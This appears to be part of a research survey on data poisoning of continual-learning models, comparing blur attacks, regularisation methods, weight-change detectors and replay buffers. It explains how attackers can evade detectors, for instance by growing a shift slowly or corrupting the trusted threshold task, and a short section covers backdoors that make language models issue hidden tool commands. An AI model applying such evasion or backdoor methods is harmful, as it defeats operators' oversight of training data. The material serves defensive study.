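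Guo, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Out-of-distribution forgetting*, found a similar gap between joint and continual training with a much smaller change to the data. They taught a network the ten digits one at a time and added a faint four-pixel square to 90% of the training images of the digit 3. With one regularisation-based method, accuracy on ordinary 3s was 92.9% straight after the network learned them and 51.9% by the end of the sequence. Without the square, the figures were 99.5% and 89.3%. The same kind of change had a negligible effect under joint training.

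In that experiment the other digits were unharmed, possibly because each task contained a single class. The network never had to tell a marked class from an unmarked one within a task, so training didn't teach it to treat a missing square as a clue. The timing also differs, since most of the damage to the 3s appeared only as the network learned later digits. A test immediately after the altered task would have shown a drop of less than seven points.

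### Full corruption and larger sets of classes

Pawlak and colleagues describe half corruption as the stronger attack even though it alters half as many images. Their own results support this on CIFAR-10 but only partly on the larger datasets. The table shows the change in final accuracy under LwF, in percentage points. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of somewhat larger photographs, here with 100 in the first task and 20 in each later one. (The −13.3 is calculated from the other averages in the paper.)

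| | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, half corruption | −18.5 | −8.3 | −13.7 | −14.5 |
| CIFAR-10, full corruption | −3.2 | −10.3 | +1.5 | −2.7 |
| CIFAR-100, half corruption | −7.1 | −17.4 | −7.4 | −8.9 |
| CIFAR-100, full corruption | −13.3 | −16.2 | −1.1 | −9.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, half corruption | −5.5 | −13.4 | −3.9 | −6.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, full corruption | −10.5 | −24.0 | −7.3 | −11.6 |

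With more classes, full corruption harmed earlier tasks more than half corruption did. Sharpness is also a weaker shortcut when five classes are blurred and five are sharp, since the model still has to tell apart the five classes in each group.

Full corruption offers no such shortcut, because every image in the task is blurred. The damage it does under LwF probably comes more from how that method works. In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) use the new task's images as substitutes for the deleted old ones, and they warned that this could lower performance if the two sets are very different. If the new images are all blurred, the penalty holds the model to its old answers on blurred images but does little to protect its answers on sharp ones. *A continual learning survey* (2019) also describes this strategy as vulnerable when the kind of input changes between tasks.

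There is also evidence against this explanation. Chen and Zhou (2025), in *Make Domain Shift a Catastrophic Forgetting Alleviator in Class-Incremental Learning*, redrew each CIFAR-100 task in a different artistic style and found that forgetting under LwF fell from 49.4 to 23.5 points. They argue that tasks which look different use more separate parts of the network and so interfere less. Strong blur could have done harm here because it destroys detail that a change of style may keep, but nobody has compared the two directly.

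### Mixed results under elastic weight consolidation

The attack had much less consistent effects on models protected by EWC.

| | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean data | 11.6 | 20.0 | 24.0 | 18.2 |
| CIFAR-10, half corruption | 3.7 | 16.7 | 24.9 | 14.8 |
| CIFAR-10, full corruption | 15.0 | 4.2 | 29.5 | 18.6 |
| CIFAR-100, clean data | 17.8 | 35.9 | 57.2 | 33.9 |
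| CIFAR-100, half corruption | 18.2 | 22.4 | 56.8 | 31.8 |

On CIFAR-10, half corruption cut accuracy on the earlier tasks from 11.6% to 3.7%, while full corruption raised it to 15.0% and also raised accuracy on the later tasks by 5.5 points. On CIFAR-100, half corruption made almost no difference to any task except the poisoned one.

The rise may be the effect that Chen and Zhou describe, although they didn't test EWC, or it may simply come from competition between classes. A model that has seen two classes only in blurred form rarely predicts them for a sharp image, so it less often mistakes an image from an earlier class, such as a ship, for one of them. Joint training under full corruption is consistent with this explanation, since accuracy on the poisoned task fell to 0.1% and accuracy on the other tasks rose by 0.7 points.

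EWC had largely failed before the attack. The model trained on clean data averaged 18.2% accuracy, while guessing among ten classes would score about 10%. We can't learn much from this model about how well EWC resists poisoning, and the small losses and gains are not good evidence that it does.

The attack also did some temporary damage that does not appear in the final figures. Straight after the poisoned CIFAR-100 task, EWC's accuracy on earlier tasks was 12.6 points below the clean model's under one variant of the attack and 7.7 points below under another. These gaps had closed by the end of the sequence because the clean model kept forgetting as it learned the remaining tasks, so an operator who ran the old tests only at the end would have found no difference.

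### How much of a class the attacker has to control

The attack is simple, but the attacker must corrupt nearly all the images in each class they target. On CIFAR-100, blurring every image in half of the task's classes was far more effective than blurring 80% of the images in those classes. Pawlak and colleagues found that weaker corruption also did harm when it covered at least 90% of the images, but even the strongest corruption had a negligible effect at lower shares. Presumably, the model learns from the remaining sharp images that the corrupted class can also be sharp.

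This makes a second supplier unusually valuable. If a second, honest supplier provided a fifth of the images in every class, the attack would lose most of its effect, and the operator wouldn't need old data, a detector, or knowledge of which supplier was bad. This protection doesn't extend to poisoning in general, because mislabelled images did severe damage at 5% of a task's data in Li and Ditzler's experiments.

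The attacker can also choose how strongly to corrupt the images. The mildest blur caused only a slight loss on the poisoned task, and stronger blur did more damage to every task. Mixing five kinds of corruption mostly weakened the attack on other tasks. The attacker therefore does best with one strong, uniform change, which is also the easiest kind for a person to notice. Someone who laid out the images by class would probably see that only one of the two classes was blurred. They might blame a bad camera, but they could reject the batch without knowing the cause.

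### Why validation accuracy looks normal

Validation images taken from the supplier's delivery have the same corruption as the training images. Under half corruption, a model that labels every sharp image "B" and every blurred one "A" classifies every validation image correctly without learning anything about the objects.

Poisoning lowered accuracy on clean test images. On CIFAR-10 under LwF, accuracy on the third task right after training was 67.2% with clean data, 56.3% with full corruption and 45.8% with half corruption. On Tiny ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 75.8%, 43.5% and 45.2%. Validation accuracy stayed at a reasonable level under every attack Pawlak and colleagues tried, well above accuracy on clean images. With clean data, the two scores were almost the same.

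The gap between the two scores is a strong sign of trouble, but an operator who holds only the supplier's images can measure only one of them. A few dozen photographs of the new classes from a separate source would expose the gap. Collecting them is easier than recovering old data, because the operator knows the current classes and can still photograph them.

A clean test of the current task is not enough by itself, though. EWC's accuracy on the poisoned CIFAR-10 task was 40.6% immediately after half corruption, compared with 34.3% on clean data. The operator would have seen this improvement while accuracy on the earlier tasks fell from 22.2% to 6.3%.

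### Comparing the model before and after the task

Pawlak and colleagues propose a defence for operators who have no old examples and no clean validation set. It looks for signs of poisoning in the task vector, the difference between the model's weights before and after training on a task. The operator follows five steps:

1. Save a copy of the weights before training on the new task.
2. Train on the task as usual.
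3. Calculate the task vector from the saved weights and the new ones, and derive an angle from it.
4. Compare the angle with a threshold from an early task that the operator assumes is clean.
5. If the angle exceeds the threshold, restore the saved weights and reject the task.

The detector is based on the idea that a model has to change in an unusual way to fit corrupted images. It measures that change without checking whether the model's answers are right, so wrong validation scores don't affect its result.

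To set the threshold, the operator trains on the early task several times from different random starting points and records the angle each time. The simplest threshold is the largest of these angles. The early task must have as many classes as the tasks the operator wants to check, and the operator must finish the repeated training before deleting the early task's data. After that, the operator needs to keep only the threshold and one saved copy of the model.

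The check is cheap compared with retraining and gives its answer immediately after training, while the suspect images still exist for someone to inspect.

### How often the detector was right

Pawlak and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-100 with LwF, setting the thresholds from angles recorded on the second task and poisoning the fourth. The table shows the percentage of tasks flagged at each of four thresholds. A percentile threshold is the angle that exceeds that percentage of the second task's angles. The interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of those angles.

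| Threshold | Clean tasks | Full corruption | Half corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 2.2 | 80 | 60 |
| 90th percentile | 2.2 | 85 | 70 |
| Maximum minus interquartile range | 8.9 | 95 | 70 |
| 75th percentile | 20.0 | 95 | 80 |

At the maximum threshold, the detector caught 80% of full-corruption attacks and 60% of half-corruption attacks, with false alarms on about 2% of clean tasks. Half corruption is harder to detect because it leaves half of the classes unaltered, yet on this dataset it did nearly as much overall harm as full corruption. Raising the threshold to one interquartile range above the maximum cut detection of half-corruption attacks to 20%.

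The 90th-percentile threshold did better than the maximum without causing more false alarms. But an operator would have to choose a threshold before seeing any attacks, whereas Pawlak and colleagues found that this one was the best of five by comparing results on tasks they had poisoned themselves.

The preprint describes a test mix of 92% clean and 8% poisoned tasks, which doesn't match its reported results. Those results fit 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones, or 31% poisoned. One false alarm among 45 clean tasks is 2.2%, and detecting 16 of the 20 poisoned tasks under full corruption and 12 under half corruption gives rates of 80% and 60%. Overall accuracy would then be 60 out of 65 (92.3%) for full corruption and 56 out of 65 (86.2%) for half corruption, as reported. With 8% poisoned tasks, the same detection rates would have given about 96% and 95%.

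In a test with 20 half-corrupted tasks and 45 clean ones, 12 of the 13 alarms were real. Few operators would face attacks that often, so even with the same detection and false-alarm rates, a smaller share of their alarms would be real.

### How many alarms would be real

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common attacks are. If 80 of 1,000 tasks are half-corrupted and the operator uses the maximum threshold, the detector flags 48 of the poisoned tasks and about 20 of the 920 clean ones, so about 70% of its alarms are real.

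If one task in a thousand is poisoned, then out of 100,000 tasks the detector flags 60 of the 100 poisoned ones and about 2,220 of the 99,900 clean ones. Under 3% of its alarms are real, even though its detection and false-alarm rates haven't changed. When attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same point about software that watches for break-ins on computer networks.

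A more sensitive threshold makes this worse. A threshold at the 75th percentile catches 80% of half-corruption attacks, but if 8% of tasks were poisoned, only about a quarter of its alarms would be real.

These calculations rest on a single false alarm in 45. The 95% confidence interval for the true false-alarm rate runs from under 0.1% to about 12%. If the rate were 12%, roughly 30% of alarms in the 8% case would be real, instead of 70%. The measured rate may also be slightly too low, because the clean test tasks seem to have included second tasks like those used to set the threshold.

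A low share of real alarms matters less if alarms are rare and easy to check. An operator who adds one task a week would get about one false alarm a year at the maximum threshold. Looking through a batch of photographs once a year is not much work, and blur is easy to see. Automatic rollback would be worse, since the operator would lose one good task a year. It makes more sense to restore the old weights provisionally, keep the data, and have someone inspect the images. For an operator who updates thousands of models on customers' devices, even a 2% rate would produce far too many alarms to check by hand, and privacy rules might forbid anyone to look.

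In the weekly case, missed attacks are the bigger worry. Four out of ten half-corrupted tasks would pass, and an operator who relied on the detector might delete the images without looking at them.

### The early task that sets the threshold

The detector relies on the early task being clean. If an attacker has corrupted it, its angles may be unusually large, and the threshold would then let later corrupted tasks through. The operator would have no warning, because there is nothing to compare the early task with. Pawlak and colleagues also found that poisoning the first task did the most lasting harm to the model. They argue that operators have much more control over the first task than over later ones, which is often true of a product that starts with data collected in-house.

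Experience with other defences suggests that operators should be careful about this assumption. Many methods for finding poisoned examples compare incoming data with a small trusted set. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean data without assuming that this set is pure, reports that five of these methods collapsed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) points out that the trusted set can be small, often under 1% of the size of the data it is used to check. That makes it more practical to inspect by hand. Unlike these methods, the task-vector detector takes a single threshold from a whole task, so a few bad images might hardly move the threshold, though nobody appears to have measured how many it would take.

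Legitimate changes in the data could also be flagged as poisoning. All the clean tasks in the test came from CIFAR-100, so they contained the same general kind of photograph as the task used to set the threshold. A real operator might start with daylight photographs and later add images taken at night or with a cheaper camera. The model may have to change as much to learn these as it does to learn blurred images, and the threshold can't distinguish the two. In the worst case, the operator would keep rejecting images of the new conditions that the model most needed to learn.

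Buffers avoid some of these difficulties. When the model could also train on 2,000 stored images, the same attack did essentially no harm to earlier or later tasks.

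## Comparing successive weight updates

Pawlak and colleagues' detector checks each update separately against a threshold set from one early task. Hu and Duan (ICML 2026) instead compare each update with the one before it. They also study when a regularisation-based learner can withstand poisoning at all, a question that experiments on particular attacks can't answer.

Their theory covers any learner that chooses its new weights w_t by minimising

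L_t(w) + ½ (w − w_{t−1})ᵀ H_t (w − w_{t−1})

L_t is the error on the current task, w_{t−1} holds the weights before that task, and H_t is a matrix that sets how strongly the penalty resists movement in each direction. EWC corresponds to one choice of H_t. An infinitely large H_t stops the weights from moving, which is equivalent to rejecting the task, so the theory also covers learners that detect and reject suspicious data.

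Without an attacker, this family of methods can be about as accurate as joint training. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* that a suitable H_t achieves this on linear problems with one shared solution. That H_t is closely related to EWC.

### Frequency, size and pattern

Hu and Duan describe an attack using three properties. In their notation, T is the number of tasks in the sequence and K is how many of them the attacker poisons.

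An attack is frequent if K grows in proportion to T, and infrequent if K stays below a fixed number however long the sequence becomes. The attack's size, M, is the total squared change that the attacker may make to one task's data, on average. The attack is unbounded if M grows at least in proportion to T, and bounded if M grows more slowly. It is shifted if the changes push the data systematically in some direction, and non-shifted if they average out to zero. For example, a supplier who blurs every image in a single task makes an infrequent, shifted attack.

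| Frequency | Size | Pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Shifted or not | No guarantee |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Shifted or not | Error shrinks towards zero with task-to-task verification |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Error shrinks towards zero, faster with robust feature defence |

These definitions describe what happens as the sequence of tasks grows without end, so an operator can't determine the category from a finite record. If ten of the first hundred tasks are poisoned, there may be no more poisoned tasks, or the attacker could keep poisoning 10% of them indefinitely.

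### When no method has a guarantee

The theorem behind the first two rows states that, for some problem instances, no regularisation-based method is certain to converge on the right answer. The proof uses a model with a single weight. Each task supplies one noisy measurement of the weight's true value, and the learner moves the weight part of the way towards that measurement.

Suppose the true value is 1 and the attacker adds 4 to every measurement. A learner that keeps learning from its data ends up at 5. A learner that changes so little in response to new data that it never reaches 5 would also never correct its own starting error on clean data, so no choice of H_t avoids both problems.

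The final weight is roughly an average of all the measurements. If the noise is not shifted, averaging T measurements can cut its variance to 1/T of the original value at best. Raising the number of tasks from 100 to 10,000 therefore does not reduce the remaining noise if the attacker also raises the variance from 100 to 10,000, since a variance of at least 1 remains in both cases.

Intuitively, a repeated shift looks exactly like a legitimate change in the data. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, describe the same difficulty for models that learn from a continuous stream. An example that looks hostile today may be valid once the world has changed. To address this, they assume that attacks make up only a small part of the stream.

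The theorem establishes only that hard instances exist, and the attacker in its proof poisons every task. Joint training would also fail there because no measurement is clean, so the example reveals little about continual learning in particular. If the attacker shifted only a tenth of the measurements, a learner that weighted all the measurements equally would be off by 0.4 instead of 4, and one that could take the median would be nearly right. The definition of "frequent" includes such cases, but the proof doesn't cover them.

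A missing guarantee may also matter little in practice. If the attacker can add only 0.01 to each measurement, the learner ends up at 1.01.

The theorem also doesn't apply to an operator with outside information. A few trusted examples would show that 5 is wrong. Comparing many sources can work as well. The algorithm of Konstantinov and colleagues accepts a source only if its data agree closely with those of at least half the others. An operator who had kept everything could compare tasks in the same way, provided that the clean ones were alike and in the majority, but deleting each task makes this comparison impossible.

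### The attribution problem

When attacks are rare, the natural defence is to reject tasks that move the weights unusually far. This defence becomes less reliable if it has already accepted a poisoned task.

In the earlier example of a single weight with a true value of 1, suppose that poison has moved the weight to 5. Each new task moves the weight halfway from its current value to the value that best fits the task's own data. The next task is clean, so it moves the weight from 5 to 3. If ordinary steps are about 0.1, a detector that judges updates by step size will treat this step of 2 as an attack, reject the task and leave the weight at 5. It will reject the next clean task for the same reason, which keeps the weight at its poisoned value.

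A poisoned task that favoured 5 would move a healthy model from 1 to 3, which is also a step of 2. The size of a step therefore doesn't show whether the update damaged the model or repaired it. Hu and Duan call this the attribution dilemma.

### Task-to-task verification

Their solution, task-to-task verification, uses the last two steps together:

1. Keep the recent weights and penalty matrices, along with the curvature of the previous task's error, which measures how sharply the error rises as the weights move away from that task's best values.
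2. Train on the new task as usual.
3. Calculate a score from the two latest steps that does not depend on where the weights were before them.
4. Compare the score with the average of the last few scores.
5. If it is far above that average, discard both updates and return to the weights from before the previous task.

The score is

d_t = ‖D¹(w_t − w_{t−1}) − D²(w_{t−1} − w_{t−2})‖

The curvatures and penalties determine how far each task should move the weights from any starting point. The operator uses them to calculate the matrices D¹ and D², which Hu and Duan defined so that the effect of the starting point w_{t−2} cancels out.

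In the one-number example, D¹ is 2 and D² is 1. The score is then the absolute value of twice the latest step minus the previous step, which always equals the distance between the values that the last two tasks favour.

| Last two tasks | Values they favour | Path of the weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, clean, after earlier poison | 1 and 1 | 5 → 3 → 2 | 0 |
| Clean, poisoned | 1 and 9 | 1 → 1 → 5 | 8 |
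| Poisoned, clean | 9 and 1 | 1 → 5 → 3 | 8 |
| Poisoned, poisoned | 9 and 9 | 1 → 5 → 7 | 0 |

The return from 5 towards 1 now scores zero, so the detector accepts the update and the model can recover. The second and third rows have the same score, so the method discards both updates. It therefore loses one good task for each isolated attack and two for each false alarm.

The experimental write-up describes returning to the checkpoint before the current task, which would discard only one update. In the third row, this would discard the clean task's update and keep the poisoned one.

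The last row shows a case that this comparison misses. Two tasks with the same poison match each other, so they score zero. The first would normally have set off the alarm when it arrived, but an attacker can avoid that by starting small. Suppose clean tasks usually score about 0.2 and the attacker increases the shift by 0.1 with every task. The scores rise to 0.3 at most, and after 40 tasks the weight is near 5. The theory gives no guarantee in this case, because the attacker poisons every task.

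*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) proves a related result for distributed training, where many machines send in updates and some may be hostile. If the rule for combining updates ignores past ones, some error always remains, because changes small enough to pass for honest variation add up over time. Task-to-task verification discards older history to solve the attribution problem, which leaves it vulnerable to the same kind of slow attack.

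In a model with many weights, the score compares only the features that both tasks share, so it is based on few features when the tasks have little in common.

### What the operator has to store

The method stores no training examples, and its storage doesn't grow with the number of tasks. According to Hu and Duan, it stores 3p² + 2p numbers for a model with p weights. The 3p² term arises because a full curvature or penalty matrix has an entry for every pair of weights.

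Storing the full matrices is impractical for all but the smallest models. For a two-million-weight network like the one van de Ven and Tolias used on permuted digits, it would take about 48 terabytes at four bytes a number. Keeping only the diagonal of each matrix, which has one entry per weight, cuts the total to five numbers per weight, or about 40 megabytes.

Like EWC, the diagonal version ignores interactions between weights. A poor estimate of curvature also brings back the problem the score is meant to solve. If the operator's estimate is half the true curvature in the one-number example, D¹ becomes 3 and D² becomes 2. The clean return from 5 to 3 to 2 then scores 1 instead of 0, and a return from further away would score more. Poor estimates are a realistic concern because the usual substitute for curvature is the Fisher information, and the most common shortcut van de Ven found for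 computing it is even cruder than an approximation that optimisation researchers had already advised against.

### The error bound

With this defence, Hu and Duan prove that the error after T tasks is

R(w_T) = O(K²/(εT))

R(w_T) is the average squared distance between the learner's weights and the true ones. K is the number of poisoned tasks, and ε is the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm anywhere in the sequence. The O notation omits a constant that depends on the noise and the data, so the formula shows how the error limit scales but not its value.

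The bound is proportional to K²/T, so doubling the number of attacks, K, quadruples it, and doubling the number of tasks, T, halves it. For example, K²/T is 1 for ten attacks in 100 tasks, 4 for twenty attacks in 100 tasks, and 0.5 for ten attacks in 200 tasks. Doubling both K and T doubles the bound, so at a steady attack rate of 10%, it grows without limit as the number of tasks increases. Halving ε also doubles the bound, because allowing fewer false alarms requires a higher threshold, and larger attacks can then stay below it.

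A rough argument explains the formula. Each task has a weight of about 1/T in the final model, and an attack that stays below the threshold can have a size of at most about √(T/ε). K such attacks pushing in the same direction can therefore move the model by about K/√(εT), and squaring that gives K²/(εT).

The threshold behind this guarantee is very loose. It equals √(T/ε) times the typical score of two clean tasks, or about 45 times that score for 100 tasks (T) and a 5% chance of a false alarm (ε). Hu and Duan chose it to hold for any kind of noise with a fixed variance. If extreme noise is rare, as with a bell curve, a much lower threshold works, and the number of attacks may even grow with T, as long as it grows more slowly than T. In their experiments, they instead flagged any score above 2.5 times the average of the previous five, a far more sensitive rule that the theorem doesn't cover.

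The proof also seems to have a gap. It limits the size only of attacks that would escape detection whatever the next task was, since the attacker can't see that task in advance. A larger attack might still escape by luck if the next task shared few features with it, and the proof doesn't appear to bound the damage in that case.

### Ten poisoned tasks in a hundred

Hu and Duan tested the detector on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each split into 100 tasks of 500 images. For CIFAR-100 they froze a large pretrained image model and trained only a final linear layer on the 768 features it produces for each image. For CIFAR-10 they trained a small convolutional network from scratch. In both cases they poisoned ten randomly chosen tasks with a systematic shift.

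The scores jumped at every attack, and the detector flagged each attack on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with the detector stayed close to that of an unattacked model. Without the detector, EWC learned more slowly, and so did replay, to a lesser degree.

Accuracy alone gave little warning of the attack on CIFAR-100. Hu and Duan tested the model on all the clean test images after every task, a better check than most operators in this position could run, and accuracy still looked stable. The attack mostly kept the model from improving, which is hard to notice without an unpoisoned model to compare with. Accuracy was less steady on CIFAR-10, which Hu and Duan attribute to the lack of pretraining.

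The test was easy partly because Hu and Duan shuffled all the images before dividing them, so every task is a random sample of the same classes. Clean tasks therefore look much alike, and any systematic shift stands out. In most of the experiments described earlier, each task brought new classes or a new kind of input, so a clean change of task might also have raised the score. Nobody has measured how often this detector would raise false alarms on such sequences.

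The attack on CIFAR-100 was also very large. It added 10 to every feature of every image in the task, which is a budget of about 38 million by the paper's measure of size. The bounded attack in another of its experiments had a budget of 2,000. An operator who had stored only the average value of each feature would probably have noticed the CIFAR-100 attack without looking at the weights.

### The assumptions behind the bound

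The theorem assumes a linear model, one true solution that all the tasks share, and an attacker who changes only labels.

The linear assumption is the easiest to accept, because many current systems freeze a pretrained model and train only a linear layer on top. For other networks, Hu and Duan rely on "lazy training", in which the weights barely move and the network behaves almost like a linear model. Real networks mostly don't seem to work this way. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, found that the convolutional networks commonly used for images perform worse in the lazy regime, and doubted that lazy training explains these networks' success. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) finds that networks which learn new features can forget much more, and that learning new features helps only when the tasks are very similar. The detector's success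 on CIFAR-10 suggests that it can work outside the lazy regime, at least on tasks as similar as those.

The assumption of one shared solution is harder to defend. It means that a single setting of the weights is right for every task, and that the best weights for each task appear to differ only because of noise. In the one-number example, if the true value changes from 1 to 3, the score is 2 with no attacker present, and the operator may discard an update that the model needed. Zhao and colleagues, who made the same assumption, expected their results to hold with some extra error if the tasks differed slightly, but warned that continual learning might not work at all if the differences were large.

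Later theory supports that caution. In *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues (2026) let the true solution vary from task to task, to reflect changes in user preferences and fraudsters' behaviour. They proved that with any fixed penalty strength, the average error eventually rises as the learner takes on more tasks, even without an attack. The best fixed strength grows roughly as T/ln T, where T is the total number of tasks the learner will face. Diluting the poison over a longer sequence is much less useful if the extra tasks also make an unpoisoned learner less accurate.

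Most of the attacks described so far alter images and leave the labels correct, so the bound doesn't apply to them. The operator also calculates the curvature from the altered images, so the attacker can influence both the step and the matrices that are supposed to correct for it. The detector worked in the CIFAR-100 experiment, which altered features and left labels alone, but the shift was so large that subtler interference would hardly have mattered.

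### Frequent noise without a shift

Rejecting tasks doesn't help when nearly every task is poisoned, because the operator would have to discard almost everything. For frequent, bounded, non-shifted noise, Hu and Duan instead change the penalty to reduce the noise's harm, a method they call robust feature defence.

An attacker with a limited budget does best to target the direction in the weights that is most sensitive to the data. The data tend to contain little information about such directions. Under this version of the EWC penalty, a direction with a hundredth of the curvature is roughly a hundred times as sensitive. The defence strengthens the penalty on the most sensitive directions until they are all equally sensitive, so the attacker no longer has a single best target. This slows learning in those directions.

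The proven gain is modest, because the error bounds with and without the defence both shrink in proportion to 1/T and differ only by a constant factor. The proof also requires the same directions to remain the most exposed throughout. In a test on CIFAR-100 with noise in every task, the defended model learned faster than ordinary EWC and lost less accuracy.

This defence would make an operator's model more robust, but it would not alert the operator to tampering with the data or leave a record of it.

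### Weight comparisons in language models

Hu and Duan leave large networks to future work. Some evidence suggests that poisoning leaves traces in the weights of larger models, but it comes from a single round of fine-tuning rather than a sequence of tasks. *SilentCall* (2026) studies backdoors that make a language model issue hidden commands to its software tools. Poisoned and clean versions scored alike on standard tests, but the poisoned weights had moved further from the original model's weights, 2.20 times as far in a model with four billion parameters and 1.46 times as far in one with eight billion. The gap remained when both versions had trained for the same number of steps. Comparing the models' internal activations separated the two versions less clearly.

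Those ratios are small compared with the peaks in Hu and Duan's experiments. The two measures of drift differ, so the threshold of 2.5 doesn't apply here, but a rule that flags only large jumps could easily miss a gap of 1.46. The comparison also requires a clean model trained with the same recipe on the same data minus the poison. The operator of a continual learning system can compare an update only with the previous one, which came from different data.

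Monitoring a model while it is in use avoids the need for a clean version to compare it with. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a method that derives warning signs from the weights of a fine-tuned language model and uses ordinary user conversations to establish their normal range. It flagged 93% to 100% of the prompts that triggered a backdoor and under 1% of ordinary prompts. It detects the attack only when someone uses the backdoor, and by then a continual learner may have trained on several more tasks.

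## Keeping a buffer of old examples

For an operator who can keep some old data, a replay buffer is a simpler defence than comparing weights. During training, the stored examples help counteract poison in the new task, because the model is still trained to get them right. After training, the operator can inspect the examples and test the model on them.

### Filling and using a buffer

Buffers in experiments are usually small. The ones in this section hold between 100 and 20,000 images, and a typical buffer of 2,000 images can hold 4% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

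The simplest way to choose examples is reservoir sampling, which gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in the buffer. If the buffer holds 2,000 examples, the 50,000th example has a 4% chance of entering and replacing a random stored one. *May the Forgetting Be with You* (2024) notes that many methods use this rule, while others prefer difficult examples, such as those with a high loss, because they reduce forgetting more. Herding does roughly the opposite and picks examples whose average is close to their class average.

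Experience replay adds some old examples to each batch of new ones. An operator can also pool all the stored and new examples. With 2,000 stored images and 10,000 new ones, one training image in six is then old. GDumb, an extreme version, uses new data only to fill the buffer, then trains a model from scratch on the buffer alone.

Even a small buffer can prevent most forgetting. Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, trained a model to recognise ordinary network traffic and seven kinds of attack, two classes at a time. Final accuracy was 0.5% with no protection against forgetting, 3.2% with EWC and 99.5% with a buffer holding 1% of each class.

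### Why stored examples are poor test material

The model trains on the stored examples repeatedly, so it can memorise them and still forget the task they came from. In *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (2019), a model scored 85% on test images from its first task, but only 40% after further training on just the few stored images from that task. Training on a mix of the stored images and the second task's data preserved much more of the first task's accuracy, and more than training on the new data alone. But *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) finds that the model still memorises the buffer under mixed training, since its loss is low on stored examples and higher on test examples from the same task.

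Because the model trains on the examples in the buffer, a high score on them is weak evidence that it remembers an old task, though a low score is a much better warning. To test the model fairly, the operator needs to retain a separate test set.

The buffer also provides evidence after the operator has discarded the rest of a task's data. If a supplier blurred every image of one class, anyone who looked at the stored images of that class would see the blur. Rare poison is harder to find this way. If 1% of a task's images are poisoned and the operator stores 20 at random, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 is poisoned.

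### One poisoned task and a clean buffer

The best evidence for buffers comes from Pawlak and colleagues, who repeated their blurring attack on a model with 2,000 stored images and no other protection against forgetting. The table gives final accuracy in per cent. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the paper's other averages.

| | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks | All tasks |
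|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean data | 73.9 | 74.8 | 86.4 | 79.1 |
| CIFAR-10, half corruption | 73.8 | about 35 | 86.9 | 71.3 |
| CIFAR-10, full corruption | 74.7 | 0.0 | 86.9 | 64.6 |
| CIFAR-100, clean data | 37.5 | 42.9 | 64.3 | 47.4 |
| CIFAR-100, half corruption | about 38 | 20.5 | 64.2 | 43.7 |
| CIFAR-100, full corruption | about 38 | 0.0 | 64.7 | 40.6 |

With a buffer, accuracy on earlier and later tasks hardly changed. Without one, half corruption on CIFAR-10 had reduced accuracy on both by more than ten points in a model protected by Learning without Forgetting. As in joint training, sharp images of other classes keep the model from associating sharpness with one new class.

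Accuracy on the poisoned task itself was lower with a buffer. Under full corruption on CIFAR-10, the model with a buffer had a final accuracy of 0% on that task, compared with 39.9% for the model without one. This is presumably because the model with a buffer never assigned a sharp image to either of the two blurred classes.

This makes the attack easier to detect. Right after the poisoned task, accuracy on clean images of its two classes was 0.1%, compared with 97.6% without the attack. A handful of clean images from another source would be enough to reveal a gap that large.

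Pawlak and colleagues poison only one task, so every example stored before it is guaranteed to be clean. They acknowledge that this guarantee is unrealistic. Their attacker also uses ordinary blur. BrainWash, which uses noise designed to cause forgetting, harmed old tasks even in models with a buffer.

### Few poisoned tasks and many

Hu and Duan compared EWC with a buffer method based on iCaRL. They stored five images per class for CIFAR-100 and ten for CIFAR-10, chose them by herding, and updated the buffer after every task. The model trained on the stored and new examples together, without the EWC penalty.

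When they poisoned 10 of the 100 tasks with a systematic shift, the buffer method did better than EWC on both datasets. They say this is because the attack alters only the current task, and the clean stored examples keep the model from moving all the way in the attacker's direction.

The result reversed on CIFAR-100 when the attacker could add noise to every task, and the buffer method did significantly worse than the regularisation-based methods. Hu and Duan attribute this to the buffer method's lack of a regularisation penalty. Without the penalty, the weights move more freely, and the attacker can concentrate the noise on the features to which the model is most sensitive.

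Another possible explanation is that the buffer contained few clean examples, which would soon happen if every task was poisoned and the buffer took its examples from those tasks. The write-up doesn't mention keeping poisoned examples out. Both effects may have contributed, and a test with a buffer of known clean examples would help to separate them.

The reversal may not come from frequency alone. The rare attack shifted the data in one direction, while the frequent one added noise that averaged out to zero. Hu and Duan also designed that noise separately for each method. An operator who expects frequent poisoning might do best to combine a buffer with a penalty, but Hu and Duan didn't test the combination.

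### When the buffer stores poison

A poisoned example in the buffer can do harm long after its task has ended. Suppose a model trains for 200 passes over each task's data, as in Pawlak and colleagues' experiments, and every pass includes the whole buffer. If a poisoned image stays in the buffer for five more tasks, the model trains on it 1,200 times instead of 200.

Alfous and Kuniyilh (2026) argue in *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* that this repetition is especially dangerous on connected devices such as sensors and smart meters. They focus on contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent similar examples alike and dissimilar ones differently. Each replay of a poisoned example would pull its representation closer to the class the attacker chose, and in a small buffer a few such examples could have a large influence. The argument is plausible,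 but the paper contains no experiments, and the authors used their own judgement to rate how strongly replay amplifies an attack. The paper also contains a leftover instruction to a writing tool, which suggests that nobody checked it carefully.

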